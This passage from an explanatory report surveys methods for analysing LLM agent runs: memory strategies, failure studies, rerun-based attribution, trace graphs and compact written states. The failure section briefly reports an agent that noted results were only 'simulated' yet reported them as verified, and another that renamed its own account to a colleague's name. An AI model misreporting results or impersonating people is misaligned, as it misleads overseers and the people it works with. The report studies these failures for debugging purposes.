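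| Rules, summaries and records of past runs | 49.3% |
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Records of past runs, with temporary advice for each task | 59.9% |

Agents that kept only records did better on average than agents that also kept rules and summaries. The best method wrote new advice from the records when it seemed useful, then deleted the advice after the task. But it also learned which kind of advice to write, so deletion may not explain all of its advantage.

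Because the models and test tasks were the same, the differences in success must come from how the agents stored and used their experience. But the agents were free to act, so stored text could change the situations they faced as well as the choices they made in them. The evidence that errors return is weaker. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found associations between earlier and later rules, but the same model wrote both and could have made the same mistake twice independently.

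#### Where errors enter long runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. It kept waiting because its transcript implied that it had asked the right person, although nothing on the screen required it to wait.

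In a November 2026 study of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, the first error that led to the failure came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 60 of these no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent noted that some distances were only "simulated" and still reported the result as verified.

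Agents sometimes noticed that they were in a loop and made a new plan. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the loop returned in another form. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have made the same error again.

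In this study, a language model read each transcript and identified the error, but nobody held the environment fixed or reran the agents. In 59% of the 88 runs where a comparison was possible, the model's choice was within one step of the error that people had marked. All of the runs failed, so the study can't show whether successful runs contain as many early errors that the agents later correct.

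In 25 of 58 logged runs of one system, a content filter stopped the main agent, and the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. These answers therefore can't be explained from the agents' histories.

### Rerunning from a chosen point

A single run shows only one of the ways an agent could have continued. To see others, researchers keep the transcript up to a chosen point and let the model continue from there many times. *Thought Anchors* (2025) applies this method to written reasoning, with 100 continuations from each sentence. If the model reaches the correct answer in 40% of continuations that start just before a sentence and 80% of those that start just after it, the sentence probably mattered.

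Small changes are hard to measure this way. With 100 continuations and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 7. A change of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 200 sentences require 20,000 continuations.

Researchers can also edit one earlier message before they rerun the agent. Suppose the text agent in the corridor reads "left" on the sign and then writes "I need to turn left at the end". If we change only the sign to "right", the agent still has its note and may turn left. If we also delete everything after the sign and let the agent continue from there, it will write a new note and turn right. Only the second test measures the total effect of the sign.

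*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) separates the direct effect of each step in a run from its total effect. The paper lists five kinds of intervention: drawing a new action from the same policy, forcing an action, forcing an observation, changing the context and changing the policy. It mainly uses the first, and it avoids deleting steps because that would leave a transcript unlike any the agent normally produces.

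Macar and colleagues found a similar problem with sentences written by hand. Inserting them into a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions. They instead generate many continuations and select one with the desired content, so that the edited text is something the model could have written. Removing an idea is harder, because the model may express it again a few sentences later. They therefore count how many attempts it takes to remove the idea, and measure its effect only when it is completely absent.

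An approach that takes less compute is to show the whole transcript to another language model and ask which step caused the failure. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) objects that such a judge also sees what happened after each step. Later steps are partly consequences of earlier ones, so using them to judge an earlier step can bias the result. The paper predicts that the judge will tend to blame steps that are too late, and recommends judging a step only by the transcript up to that point and by what happens in reruns. Wang, Wen and colleagues' annotator also read complete transcripts, so the objection applies to their results too.

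### Graphs of one run or many

Transcripts can be too long to read. The 3,973 recorded runs of coding agents in *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) average 35,664 lines each. The tool turns each run into a graph with about 35 nodes and 50 arrows on average. If an agent keeps searching the same files or repeating the same checks, the graph shows a loop.

*TraceView* (2026) draws a single run in more detail, with separate nodes for each thought, action and result. *Atlas* (2026) reviews other tools, which connect each tool call to the earlier results it depended on. These connections show that information could have reached a later step, but not that it changed what the agent did. Testing whether it did requires rerunning the agent with different information.

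*TraceGraph* (2026) combines many runs of the same task, including runs by different models, into one graph. It connects similar steps, then looks for steps that are the only link between two parts of the graph, where a run may change strategy. In a check of 100 crossings of these links, 82 matched a change of strategy or phase that people could recognise, 4.6 times the rate for random pairs of consecutive steps.

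A merged graph, like the policy graph of the corridor, can contain paths that no run took. It is most useful for choosing where to rerun the agent.

### Agents that act from a short written state

Developers can avoid having to explain a long transcript by making the agent work without one. In *SKILL.state* (2026), the model receives only a fixed procedure, a structured state and the newest observation, not earlier observations, actions or reasoning. If two histories lead to the same state and newest observation under the same procedure, the model must give the same action probabilities after both.

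Chittepu and colleagues use a short Python program to maintain the state:

sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

This has the same form as a recurrent network's memory update, but a person can read both the program φ and the state. In a task where the agent must find and move an object, the state includes the agent's location, the places it has searched, what it is holding and the current phase. When the agent finds the object, the program deletes the list of places left to search.

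The researchers searched for a separate program for each of ten types of household and science tasks. A language model proposes changes to a program, and the researchers test each version by running the agent. They accept a version if the agent's success stays within 10% of its success with the full transcript and its prompts are shorter than with the starting program. The table shows the average success over three rounds of testing on new examples. In the "recent steps" column, the agent received only the latest part of its transcript, cut to about the same length as the written state.

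| Task | Full transcript | Written state | Recent steps | Input saved by written state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object | 99.3% | 95.7% | 70.2% | 71% |
| Heat an object and move it | 77.8% | 85.2% | 60.5% | 69% |
| Move two objects | 92.0% | 88.5% | 90.8% | 7% |
| Genetics experiment | 69.4% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 38% |
| All ten types | 80.2% | 81.9% | 71.9% | – |

Overall, using the written state instead of the full transcript did not measurably reduce performance. The written state scored 1.7 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3, so a small loss remains possible. It also scored 10 points higher than the recent steps, which suggests that its advantage comes from what it keeps, not just from being short. In a longer navigation task, it reduced the input by 95%.

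The method didn't always find a compact state. For moving two objects and for one group of physics tasks, the best program kept the last 40 steps instead. The search also took 5,948 trial runs and 17.7 million tokens for the ten types of task. Most of the programs are between 165 and 428 lines long, so reading one takes some effort.

Other ways of shortening the transcript can reduce success more. Chittepu and colleagues also tested ACON, in which a language model learns how to summarise the history. In a single round of testing, its success rate was 25% on the heating task, compared with 74% for the full transcript, and 42% on moving two objects, compared with 90%. It did better than the full transcript on a task that involved cooling an object, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

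*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk of losing a detail by storing references to the original tool results, which the agent can open when it needs them. The agent did 4.55 percentage points better on one benchmark and 13.95 points better on another than the same model using its full transcript, with over 40% fewer tokens on both. But because the agent can still open old results, the current written state may not contain everything that could affect its next action.

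Replacing the full transcript with a short written state changes the policy, as pruning a machine does. Chittepu and colleagues' search compares only success, so the resulting program explains the new agent, but not necessarily the one that used the full transcript.

For the new agent, however, the written state makes verification easier. A tool like the memoryless verifier could query the model once for each combination of environment state and written state, instead of once for each history. That would be practical only if there are few combinations. A written state that records a position and a few yes-or-no facts might qualify, but one that keeps the last 40 steps would not.
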